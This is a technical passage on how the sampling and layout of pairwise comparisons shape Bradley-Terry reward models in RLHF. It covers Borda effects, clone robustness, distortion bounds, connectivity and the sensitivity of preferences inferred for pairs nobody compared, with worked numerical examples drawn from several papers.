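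The Borda connection also explains why the reward doesn't track how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda count with expected utility, which averages how much each annotator values an answer. The Borda count uses only the share of alternatives that each annotator values less. Once an annotator prefers an answer to nearly all the alternatives, valuing it ten times as much adds almost nothing to its score. In one of their examples, a minority of low-income students care a lot about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need, and preference learning gives these students too little weight. The share of alternatives that an answer beats also depends on which alternatives are in the pool, so the comparison distribution affects the reward here too.

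The result concerns the order of single answers and doesn't carry over to mixtures of answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example where the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and three answers X, Y and Z have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose a constraint forces a policy to produce X twice as often as Y. A mixture of two thirds X and one third Y has an expected reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always answering Z. But annotators prefer Z to an answer from that mixture 50.5% of the time, because Y's high reward raises the mixture's expected reward by more than it raises the mixture's chance of being preferred to Z.

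### A majority favourite that loses

The sampling can change the top answer even without a preference cycle. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A-B-C from best to worst, 5% rank them A-C-B, and 45% rank them B-C-A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, and the majorities agree on the order A, B, C. But annotators are divided over A, which 55% rank first and 45% rank last, whereas almost all of them prefer B to C.

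Let a, b and c be the shares of the three answers in the policy that supplies the comparisons. The win rates of A and B are

W(A) = 0.50a + 0.55b + 0.55c,
W(B) = 0.45a + 0.50b + 0.95c.

Since a + b = 1 − c, the difference is

W(A) − W(B) = 0.05(1 − c) − 0.40c = 0.05 − 0.45c.

A therefore gets the top reward only if C makes up less than 1/9 of the sampled answers. Above that share, B gets it. How the other answers are split between A and B doesn't affect which of the two comes first. A does slightly better than B in comparisons against A or B, but B does much better against C, which outweighs A's advantage when enough of the comparisons are with C.

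The table shows the fitted scores when A and B are equally common. It also shows the optimal policy for a penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer probability 1/3. In every row, the optimal policy gives C a probability below 0.01%.

| Share of C among sampled answers | Top reward | Lead over the other of A and B | Policy's probabilities of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
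| 1% | A | 0.18 | 86%, 14% |
| 5% | A | 0.11 | 75%, 25% |
| 1/9 | Tie | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| 20% | B | 0.17 | 16%, 84% |
| 1/3 | B | 0.44 | 1%, 99% |
| 50% | B | 0.83 | under 0.1%, over 99.9% |

Comparisons with C determine whether the model scores A or B higher, even though the trained policy almost never produces C. When every pair is compared equally often, the model predicts that 39% of people prefer A to B, but 55% do. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't correct this, because the scores already match every answer's win rate.

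Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a smaller example of the same kind, in which five people rank three colours. Three people rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. A majority rank blue first, but red has more pairwise wins, 7 to blue's 6, so red gets the top reward with equal sampling. Without green, blue would win 3–2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. The same calculation as above shows that blue gets the top reward if green makes up less than one fifth of the sampled answers.

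B is not obviously the wrong answer in the first example, since many people would accept a compromise that hardly anyone ranks last over an answer that 45% rank last. But the share of C among the sampled answers determines whether B wins, and a developer who samples from whichever model is at hand hasn't chosen that share with this question in mind.

### From the policy back to the reward

Developers often train a policy, collect comparisons of its answers, fit a new reward model and train again. In RLHF, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, the model changes as the data come in, unlike the candidates in an election, who stay the same while people vote. Each reward model therefore shapes the policy whose answers are compared to fit the next one.

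If the team starts by sampling all three answers equally in the 55–55–95 example, the first reward puts B ahead of A by 0.44. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the trained policy answers B about 99% of the time, A about 1%, and C about twice in a million. The team then collects new comparisons from this policy and fits a reward to those alone. C's share is now far below 1/9, so the new reward puts A ahead of B by 0.20. Training with the same penalty and the original reference policy gives A 88% of the time and B 12%. C is still rare in the third round, so A still ranks first.

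The annotators' preferences never changed, and each reward correctly ranks the answers by their win rate against the answers they were compared with. B has the highest win rate against the original mix of answers, at 63% to A's 53%, while A has the highest against the first trained policy, at 55%. The ranking reversed because the first policy stopped producing the poor answers that had put B ahead.

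Keeping the old data changes the outcome. If the team pools equal numbers of sampled pairs from the first two rounds, B stays ahead by 0.40, because nearly every pair in the second round consists of two copies of B and carries no information. If the team discards identical pairs and gives the two rounds equal weight, A and B are almost exactly level. Whether the team discards identical pairs and how it weights old data can therefore determine which answer the next policy favours.

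*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that a reward model must be completely relearned after each round, whereas a model that directly predicts the preference between two answers doesn't, in the ideal case, depend on how the pair was sampled. Relearning keeps the reward matched to the current policy, but the top answer may not settle. In the three-answer cycle, a policy that nearly always answers A makes C the top answer in the next round, since C beats A. A policy that nearly always answers C then makes B the top answer, and B leads back to A. With a weak penalty, a fixed reference policy and only fresh data in each round, this rotation continues for as long as training does.

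## Worst-case results: near-duplicate answers and lost welfare

In the 55–55–95 example, the share of C among the sampled answers decided whether A or B came first. A developer can change such a share accidentally, because a language model that answers the same prompt many times often produces several versions of one answer. Researchers have used this and similar situations to prove worst-case results about RLHF. A worst-case proof needs only one bad example. The example rules out a general guarantee, but its details matter because it may be too unusual to tell us much about ordinary datasets.

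### A copy that changes the winner

In the earlier three-answer cycle, all scores are equal when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Adding a copy of B with one adjective changed makes four answers and six pairs. Annotators compare all six pairs equally often and are indifferent between the two versions of B.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
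| A | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/2 |
| Copy of B | 1/3 | 1/2 | – | 2/3 | 3/2 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 4/3 |

A now comes first because it beats both versions of B. The fitted scores put A 0.17 above B and 0.34 above C, exactly as when annotators compared A with C half as often as the other pairs. This is because the copy doubles the number of times A and C are each compared with a version of B, but adds no comparisons between A and C. With ten versions of B, A's lead over C grows to 1.03. As more versions are added, the scores approach those of a dataset with no A–C comparisons.

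Copying an answer helps the answer that beats it, not the copied answer. Copying C would therefore put B first, and copying A would put C first.

Adding a copy can also change the winner when the preferences contain no cycle. In the 55–55–95 example, suppose a pool contains nine versions of A and B in total and one of C. C's share is 10%, just under the threshold of 1/9, so the Condorcet winner A ranks first. Adding a second version of C raises its share to 18%, and B ranks first.

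The property that fails here is known in voting theory as independence of clones, which Tideman introduced in 1987. A voting rule satisfies it if adding near-identical candidates doesn't change which kind of candidate wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to reward models. The paper describes each answer by a list of numbers, such as an embedding from a language model, and assumes that an annotator's rewards for two answers are close whenever the lists are close. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new answer a score within δ of the existing one's. The definition covers only datasets whose observed win shares equal the true preference probabilities,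 so it doesn't account for sampling noise.

The standard method fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(x)², which keeps all scores finite. When every pair has equal weight, the fitted scores satisfy

observed average win rate of x = λ · r(x) + predicted average win rate of x.

The right-hand side increases with r(x) in the same way for every answer, so the penalty doesn't change the earlier result that scores rank answers by average win rate. It is then enough to find a population in which adding a copy changes which answer has the highest average win rate.

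In their population, 40% of annotators rank the answers A-B-C, 30% rank them C-A-B and 30% rank them B-C-A. Each annotator chooses an answer over the next one down with odds of 10 to 1, and their favourite over their least favourite with odds of 100 to 1. The summed win rates, counting half a win for each answer against itself, are 1.59 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.41 for C. Adding a copy of C raises A's total by 0.45 and B's by 0.64, so B overtakes A, 2.14 to 2.04. The copy is at distance zero from C, so no choice of ε can prevent this change.

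A developer could avoid this failure by merging exact duplicates before training, but B would keep most of its lead if the copy were a paraphrase with almost the same win rates as C. No merging rule removes every near-duplicate. Procaccia and colleagues instead propose a weighted likelihood that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours.

The researchers also tested the effect on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. The researchers trained one neural reward model on the original comparisons and another on a dataset with extra near-duplicates. The first model gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance, and the second to descriptions about art. Each description appeared in only one comparison, so the effect doesn't depend on annotators seeing the same text repeatedly.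 But the researchers designed the case to show the problem, and they warn that a prompt this simple may not normally produce such distinct groups of answers. They make no claim about how common harmful near-duplicates are.

### Measuring the loss in average utility

A change of winner matters little if the two answers are about equally good. To measure the damage, we need to know how much annotators value each answer, which we can learn only in part from comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with two answers. In one population, every annotator's score for B is log 2 (0.69) higher than for A, so annotators choose A a third of the time. In another, B's score is 6.91 higher than A's for half the annotators and 0.69 lower for the other half. Annotators again choose A a third of the time, but B's average lead is now 3.11. Even unlimited comparisons of A and B can't distinguish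 the two populations if each annotator makes only one choice.

Voting theorists measure the harm from such missing information by distortion, which compares the chosen winner with the best candidate under the least favourable utilities that fit the ballots. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, recommend the concept for RLHF but warn that it doesn't apply directly. Voters usually rank all the candidates, whereas annotators see only some of the possible answers, and there is no guarantee about which annotators compare which answers.

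Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out a version for a single prompt. Each annotator assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β sets how reliably annotators pick the answer they value more. If they choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is log 99, about 4.60. The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all populations, of

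(highest average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the policy the method returns).

A distortion of 3 means that in some population the method delivers only a third of the utility it could have. The analysis assumes that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so any misspecification comes from disagreement between annotators. It also assumes unlimited data, a policy that can assign any probabilities to the answers, and at least some comparisons of every pair.

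The permitted policies are those whose KL divergence from the reference policy does not exceed a fixed limit. RLHF normally uses a penalty instead, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the best policy under a penalty is also the best under a limit equal to its own divergence. An upper bound on distortion therefore also applies to penalised training, as long as the trained policy is compared only with policies that diverge no further from the reference.

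If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = β / (4σ(β) − 2),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.60. To see why, suppose 19% of annotators give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while 81% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. The 19% choose the special answer almost every time, and the 81% lean only slightly towards the alternatives, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it.

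Here are the worst cases for RLHF and for Nash learning, a method that looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time:

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on drift, both answers drawn independently | Between 3.1 and 5.5 at β = 4.60 | 2.34 at β = 4.60 |
| Limit on drift, both answers drawn independently | Grows at least exponentially with β | The same |
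| Answers of a pair drawn jointly | No upper bound at any β | The same |

In the first setting, RLHF can't do worse than D². It selects the answer with the highest win rate against the sampled answers, and a high win rate guarantees some minimum average utility. Nash learning reaches D in every setting, however often each pair appears, as long as no pair is missing.

### When the best-rewarded answer is out of reach

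The second row of the table involves an answer C that dominates the comparisons but that the trained policy can hardly ever produce. In this example, β = 4.60 and 95% of annotators assign utilities of 0.2 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C. The other 5% assign 1 to B and 0 to both A and C. The average utility is therefore 0.19 for A and 0.05 for B.

Almost everyone in the majority prefers C to either alternative. Valuing A at 0.2 instead of 0 raises their chance of picking A over C only from 1.0% to 2.5%. The minority picks B over C 99% of the time but is indifferent between A and C. Overall, B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C 4.8% of the time. If 98% of the sampled answers are C, this small difference outweighs A's 68% win rate in direct comparisons with B, so B gets a higher reward than A.

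C gets the highest reward, so an unrestricted policy would choose it. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability between A and B and almost never gives C. The limit on drift can then be loose enough to let the policy move from A to B but too tight to let it reach C. In that case, RLHF chooses B, and average utility is about a quarter of what A would provide.

With more reliable annotators, a smaller minority is enough to put B ahead, and the loss grows exponentially with β. But a β of 10 is hard to believe for people judging text, because an annotator would then choose a worthless answer over a perfect one only once in 22,000 comparisons. The full proof also sets the reference policy's probability of C below 10⁻⁸⁶ even at β = 4.60, and uses almost 400 copies of C to make it dominant. These values aren't meant to be the mildest that would work, though, and the example above with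 98% C needs no copies.

The more important condition is that the sampled answers differ greatly from those of the reference policy. This could happen if a team trains a weaker model on comparisons of a stronger model's answers. For InstructGPT the mismatch was probably far smaller, since most of the compared answers came from models much like the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when comparisons come from the reference policy itself, where they have only the lower bound in the first row.

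### A chain of small improvements that makes things worse

The results in the first two rows assume that the two answers in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a developer can instead choose which answers to pair, RLHF has no upper bound. The proof builds a sequence of answers in which each one narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average utility.

Three equal groups of annotators each give the first answer a utility of 1/3. Each new answer has zero utility for the group that valued the previous one most, and the other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what that group loses. Average utility falls, but two of the three groups prefer the new answer. The third group's loss is more than twice either gain, but it has less than twice the effect on the overall percentage who choose the new answer, because the logistic function flattens out for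 large differences.

With β = 4.60, the first four answers are as follows:

| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Preferred to the previous answer by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | 54.3% |

If annotators compare only neighbouring answers, the comparison graph is a path, so the model fits every compared pair exactly and the scores rise from answer 1 to answer 4. Answer 4 scores 0.28 higher than answer 1, so the model predicts that 57% prefer answer 4 to answer 1, when only 44% do. If annotators instead compare all six pairs equally often, with the same utilities, the order reverses and answer 1 scores highest, followed by 2, 3 and 4.

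Gölz and colleagues extend the sequence indefinitely and prove that the average utility falls towards zero. They give neighbouring pairs nearly all the comparisons and spread a tiny share over the other pairs, because their assumptions require every pair to appear. For a long enough sequence, RLHF without a binding limit picks the last answer, and its distortion exceeds any given number.

However, the losses grow slowly as the chain gets longer. With the same construction at β = 4.60, the tenth answer still has an average utility of 0.18, a loss of less than a factor of two. A tenfold loss takes roughly 260 answers and a hundredfold loss more than 25,000, with almost no comparisons between distant members of the chain. No ordinary dataset for a single prompt looks like this. A short chain is more plausible, for instance if a team compares each new version of a model only with the version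 before it. Even a short chain can reverse a ranking, as in the four-answer case, but the loss there is less than a fifth of the available utility.

### One label for every pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a more reassuring result, which may explain why RLHF works well in practice even though the reward model can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Because of the cost of labelling, developers usually pay for one label per comparison, so each recorded preference is 0% or 100% rather than a share such as 55%. Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, if one answer wins its comparison with every other answer, the reward model ranks it first. If the labels agree with a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

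The theorem assumes that exactly one annotator compares each pair. Every answer is then in the same number of comparisons, and the scores rank answers by how many they win. Among n answers, a Condorcet winner wins n − 1 comparisons and every other answer wins at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner scores highest. The small penalty on large scores keeps its score finite without changing the order.

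Suppose W beats X, Y and Z, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z. If the dataset leaves out the W–X comparison, W and X have both beaten Y and Z and lost to nobody. They tie under the penalty on large scores, and without it the likelihood doesn't determine the gap between them. Leaving out one of the winner's victories can't do more harm than this, because a rival can tie only if it beat everyone else, and it can't overtake an unbeaten answer that faced the same opponents. But if the dataset also leaves out the W–Y comparison, X has two wins to W's one and comes first.

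A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to the winner of the collected labels, which may not be the winner in the population. In the 55–55–95 example, A is the population's Condorcet winner. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), while B wins both of its own about 43% of the time (0.45 × 0.95). Under the theorem, B therefore ranks first more often than A. If one annotator labels all three pairs consistently, A ranks first 55% of the time.

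A does even worse when A–B comparisons are left out. With one label on each remaining pair, B comes first alone 43% of the time and A only 3%, and in most other cases the two tie. With many labels per pair, they no longer tie. B beats C 95% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time, so B's fitted reward is 2.74 higher than A's. The model therefore predicts that 94% prefer B to A, when 45% do.

Xiao and colleagues describe the favourable result as largely incidental, a by-product of collecting only one label per comparison. The result may also weaken across prompts, because a neural reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts, each with its own single labels, can't fit every label separately. If answers like A beat answers like B in 55% of those prompts, the model is in effect fitted to a 55% win rate, and its scores again depend on how often each kind of answer is compared with the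 others.

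## Missing pairs and limited data

The reversals so far come from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. But the choice of pairs can also decide which answer scores higher when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, because real datasets are finite and most of their answers appear in only one comparison. In some datasets, no finite scores maximize the likelihood.

### When the scores are finite and unique

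The recorded comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each one. If every answer can be reached from every other by following arrows, maximum likelihood gives exactly one finite set of scores, once a convention fixes the free constant. This is equivalent to Ford's 1957 condition that, however the answers are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison with the other.

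This is enough because, whichever group has the lower scores, at least one of its items has beaten an item in the other group. The log-likelihood of that result falls without limit as the gap between the groups' scores widens. The total log-likelihood therefore eventually falls in every direction, and because it is strictly concave, it has a single maximum.

The fitted reward gap between two groups of responses is undetermined if nobody compared them, and infinite if one group won every comparison. Suppose response A beats B in 9 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in all 10. The gap between A and B is log 9, or 2.20, but the gap between B and C is infinite. An infinite gap can arise by chance when there are few comparisons. If 90% of annotators prefer B to C, B wins all of ten comparisons 35% of the time, but all of fifty only 0.5% of the time.

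In RLHF, fitting a separate score to each answer by maximum likelihood would almost never give finite scores, because each answer has usually won or lost all its comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare each answer with only one other, and only once.

The usual cure is regularisation, such as the earlier penalty (λ/2) Σ r² on large scores, but λ then determines how large the gaps are. If A beats B in their only comparison, the penalised fit satisfies σ(−d) = λd/2, where d is A's lead:

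| Penalty λ | A's lead over B | Predicted preference for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 98% |

When no comparisons connect two groups, the penalty determines how their scores compare. Within each group, observed and predicted wins both add up to the number of comparisons, so they cancel when we sum the conditions for the maximum, leaving the group's scores to sum to zero. If A beats B three times out of four and C beats D three times out of four, A and C get the same score, even if every annotator would prefer D to A. Using the penalty therefore amounts to assuming that the two groups are equally good on average. A Bayesian prior works in the same way because, as Fang and colleagues note, the most probable scores under a prior are a regularised maximum-likelihood estimate.

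### How the layout of comparisons affects precision

Suppose a team collects 900 comparisons of ten answers that are nearly equal in quality. When annotators split almost evenly on a pair, the estimate of its reward gap from n comparisons has a variance of about 4/n. If the team arranges the answers in a chain and compares each one only with the next, with 100 comparisons for each of the nine pairs, each estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of these nine estimates, so its variance is about 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 and its standard error is about 0.6.

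Alternatively, the team could spread the comparisons over all 45 pairs, 20 to each. The direct comparisons of any two answers then estimate the difference between their rewards with a variance of 0.2. Each of the other eight answers provides an indirect estimate, with a variance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The direct estimate has a precision of 1/0.2 = 5 and the indirect ones add 8/0.4 = 20, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1/25 = 0.04 and a standard error of 0.2.

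| Layout | Standard error between neighbours in the chain | Standard error between the ends | Connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of 9 pairs | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| All 45 pairs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.22 |

If the true gap between the ends is 0.5, the chain puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time and the full layout less than 1% of the time. The chain is no more precise than the full layout even for neighbouring pairs, the only pairs it compares.

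Bottlenecks have a similar effect. Suppose a team makes thousands of comparisons among an old model's answers and thousands among a new model's, but only ten near-even comparisons between the two sets. The standard error of the estimated score gap between any old answer and any new one is then at least 0.63, however many more comparisons the team makes within each set. Most pairs can still go uncompared, however. According to Fang and colleagues, when pairs are chosen at random among n answers, maximum likelihood can estimate all the scores accurately once the chance of comparing a given pair is of the order of log(n)/n, about the level where the comparison graph becomes connected. For 1,000 answers, this is around 0.7% of the pairs, or roughly 3,500.

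The last column of the table comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per answer. Its off-diagonal entries are the pairs' shares of the comparisons with a minus sign, and each diagonal entry is the total share of the pairs that include that answer. For any list of numbers v, one per answer,

vᵀLv = Σ w(A, B) · (v(A) − v(B))².

If v is an error in the scores, vᵀLv measures how much it changes the gaps between compared pairs, which are all the data can constrain. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero, because adding a constant to every score changes no gap. The second-smallest is the minimum of vᵀLv over errors that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one. This eigenvalue is also zero if the graph is disconnected, because all the scores in one piece can shift relative to the rest without changing any compared gap. It is small in a chain, because an error that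 builds up gradually from one end to the other changes each neighbouring gap only slightly.

Pukdee and colleagues generalise this to any class of reward models. They define connectivity as the minimum, over all pairs of reward functions f and g in the class, of

The ratio is the average squared difference between the gaps of f and g on compared pairs, divided by the variance of f − g over the answers that matter, with that variance averaged over prompts.

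Low connectivity means that two reward functions can almost agree on every pair in the training data and still disagree widely elsewhere. When each answer has its own score and all m answers count equally, connectivity is m times the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue. The full layout's connectivity is about twenty times the chain's. This difference is larger than the ninefold difference in variance for the two end answers because connectivity depends on the worst pattern of errors across all ten answers rather than the worst pair.

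For a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. The matrix describes how the features differ within compared pairs, relative to how much they vary over the answers that matter. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. If the team draws both answers of every pair independently, each feature difference has variance 2, so connectivity is 2. If the team matches answers for length, so that length differences have a variance of only 0.01, connectivity falls to 0.01. The team can then estimate the weight on accuracy well but learns almost nothing about whether annotators like long answers.

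The error bound covers a reward model that can represent the true scores, all of which lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of the fitted gaps is at most a constant times

(1/connectivity) · (1/c_B) · (complexity + M_B · √(log(2/δ)/n)).

The complexity term measures how easily the class of reward models fits random labels on n comparisons. M_B = log(1 + exp(2B)) bounds the loss on a single comparison, and c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) is the likelihood's minimum curvature. The proof first uses the curvature to turn a small excess loss into a small error on the compared pairs, then divides by connectivity to extend this to all the pairs that matter. The bound is pessimistic. Its data term shrinks as 1/√n, so offsetting a halved connectivity would take four times as many comparisons, whereas the variances in the ten-answer example shrink as 1/n. If the reward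 model can't represent the true scores, the general version of the bound has an additional term. Low connectivity magnifies this term too, and more data doesn't remove it.

A reward model can misrank a pair only if its error on that pair is at least as large as the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues therefore pick a threshold k, count all pairs with smaller gaps as misranked, and bound how often errors reach k on the rest. Suppose 90% of pairs have gaps of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.025. Errors of 0.5 or more can then affect at most 0.025/0.25 = 10% of pairs, so the model ranks at least 80% correctly. Their simulations are partly consistent with this. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

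### Inferring a pair that nobody compared

If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the model infers the preference between A and C by multiplying odds. The arithmetic is reliable when preferences are moderate, but Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that it becomes fragile when they are nearly unanimous. With p = P(A ≻ B) and q = P(B ≻ C), the inferred preference is

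P(A ≻ C) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Suppose 99% of annotators prefer A to B and 1% prefer B to C. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, which cancel, so the model predicts that 50% prefer A to C. If the first figure is 98% instead, its odds are 49 to 1 and the prediction falls to 33%. A change of one percentage point on a compared pair therefore changes the prediction for the missing pair by 17 points. If a policy is trained on this reward model with a penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and C equal probability, the same change reduces A's share of the two from 50% to under 0.1%.

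In this example both A and C are far better than B. The dataset shows that each of them beats a bad answer almost every time, which is poor evidence about which of the two is better. Strong preferences in the same direction cause no such trouble. If 99% prefer A to B and 99% prefer B to C, the model predicts 99.99% for A over C, and lowering the first figure to 98% hardly changes this. The derivative of the inferred preference with respect to p is

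q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)²,

which is 1 when both preferences are even and about 25 at the 99% and 1% of the example. From the formula Xu and Kankanhalli give for the size of the sensitive region, the derivative exceeds 2 for about 7% of all possible combinations of p and q, and exceeds 5 for about 1%. These shares would describe a dataset only if its preferences were spread evenly over all values. A dataset that mostly pairs good answers with obviously bad ones would have many more sensitive combinations.

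Sampling noise alone can produce changes of this size. With 100 comparisons of each pair, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the pairs shows no upsets at all, in which case Ford's condition fails and the inferred gap is infinite or undefined. Near-unanimous pairs need about 25 times as many comparisons as even ones for the same precision. Training noise has a similar effect. In one of Xu and Kankanhalli's examples, the dataset contains preferences of 99% and 2%, but two trained models reproduce the first as 99.99% and 98.01%. By the formula, one model predicts 99.5% for the missing pair and the other 50%. (The paper gives 96% for the first prediction, which doesn't follow from its own equation.)

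Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the score gap, so it isn't specific to the logistic curve. The Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve, predicts 39% after the change in the example above, compared with 33% for the logistic curve. The predicted preference for the missing pair therefore also depends on which curve the developer assumes, and near-unanimous comparisons give little help in choosing one.

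Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the Bradley-Terry model without a separate reward model by deriving each answer's reward from the policy's own probabilities. The training data contained stated preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one pair at 99%, varied a second from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and left out the third. The model's preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the data. This supports the formula only weakly. With the first pair at 99%, the formula predicts a rise from 0% to 84% as the second pair goes from 0% to 5%, but the researchers report that some of the large changes happened outside the sensitive region. They suggest the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation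 as possible reasons.

Developers face a trade-off in choosing pairs. Annotators label pairs with large reward gaps more consistently, but each such label gives less information about the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues' error bound for score gaps is worst for near-certain preferences, so they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. But they also recommend comparing answers to different prompts, partly because those gaps tend to be larger and annotators make fewer mistakes.

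### What a shared network changes

When Sun and colleagues wrote, Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical reward-modelling dataset with N answers has only N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. With 20,000 answers, the dataset would have 10,000 comparisons and would need roughly 200,000.

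Reward models work with so little data because they score all answers with one function instead of estimating a separate score for each. The network converts each prompt and answer into a list of features, called an embedding, and the function maps these features to a score. If the function is linear, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between winners and losers. Each comparison of a short answer with a long one then helps estimate a single weight on length, and a choice between two answers about a recipe can affect the scores of answers about tax law.

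A missing pair on one prompt matters little if annotators compared similar answers on other prompts. But if they never compared two types of answer on any prompt, the network has to estimate the preference between them from comparisons with other types or from features the two types share.

Sharing parameters doesn't guarantee a finite fit either. If some weighting of the features scores every winner above its loser, scaling up that weighting keeps raising the likelihood. With fewer comparisons than the 4,096 features, such a weighting exists for any labels, as long as the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent. The size of the score gaps then depends on when the developer stops training, or on weight decay, which penalises large parameters much as the earlier penalty limits large scores.

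Sun and colleagues prove that a multilayer network on a fixed embedding converges to the true preference probabilities if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding. The guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size. The main factor in the error bound shrinks as n to the power −(1 + α)β/((1 + α)β + d), where n is the number of comparisons, α and β describe the regularity of the problem, and d is the number of features. With α = 1, β = 2 and 4,096 features, a thousandfold increase in data reduces this factor by less than 1%. Reward models in practice must benefit from structure that the theorem doesn't assume, such as rewards that depend on only a few directions in the embedding. The bound also applies only to the average error over comparisons like those in the training data, so it doesn't cover types of pair that the dataset leaves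 out.

A more flexible network isn't necessarily safer on such pairs. Pukdee and colleagues note that enlarging the class of reward models can lower connectivity but never raise it, because connectivity is a minimum over all functions in the class. They suggest computing it for a linear model first, since if it is low there, it will be at least as low for any richer class that contains the linear model.

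### The three-answer cycle as three styles

We can restate the three-answer cycle for a dataset with at most one compared pair per prompt. A, B and C now stand for brief, step-by-step and conversational answers, with the same two-thirds majorities as before. A team collects one label on each of 9,000 prompts, comparing A with B on half of the prompts and B with C on the other half.

The fitted scores are the same as in the earlier case without A–C comparisons, with A leading C by about 1.39. The standard error of this lead is only 0.045, so a developer would have no statistical reason to doubt it, but the true log-odds of A being preferred to C are −0.69. No single prompt looks unusual, because each has exactly one compared pair. A developer would notice the missing A–C comparisons only by classifying the answers by style and counting the comparisons.

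This version needs several assumptions:

- The reward model gives all answers in the same style the same score, on every prompt.
- It can distinguish the three styles.
- The prompts and annotators behind the A–B comparisons resemble those behind the B–C comparisons, and the team's choice of pairs is unrelated to how good the particular answers are.
- The stated preferences hold on average over these prompts.

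*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) provides part of the justification. It proves that, for a single prompt, a reward model can do no better than fit the average preference over answers that its features don't distinguish. Extending the average across prompts is an additional step that can fail.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt, and the order of the styles from best to worst is A-B-C on the first, B-C-A on the second and C-A-B on the third. Within each kind, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with a gap of 2 between neighbours in the order. Averaged over the prompts, the preferences form a cycle, in which 59% prefer A to B, 59% prefer B to C and 59% prefer C to A. A reward model that scores only style, trained without A–C comparisons, predicts that 68% prefer A to C, but only 41% do. The cycle comes entirely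 from ignoring the prompt, so a reward model that also distinguishes the kinds of prompt can fit all the preferences. With enough data, it recovers the right gap between A and C for each kind, even without A–C comparisons.

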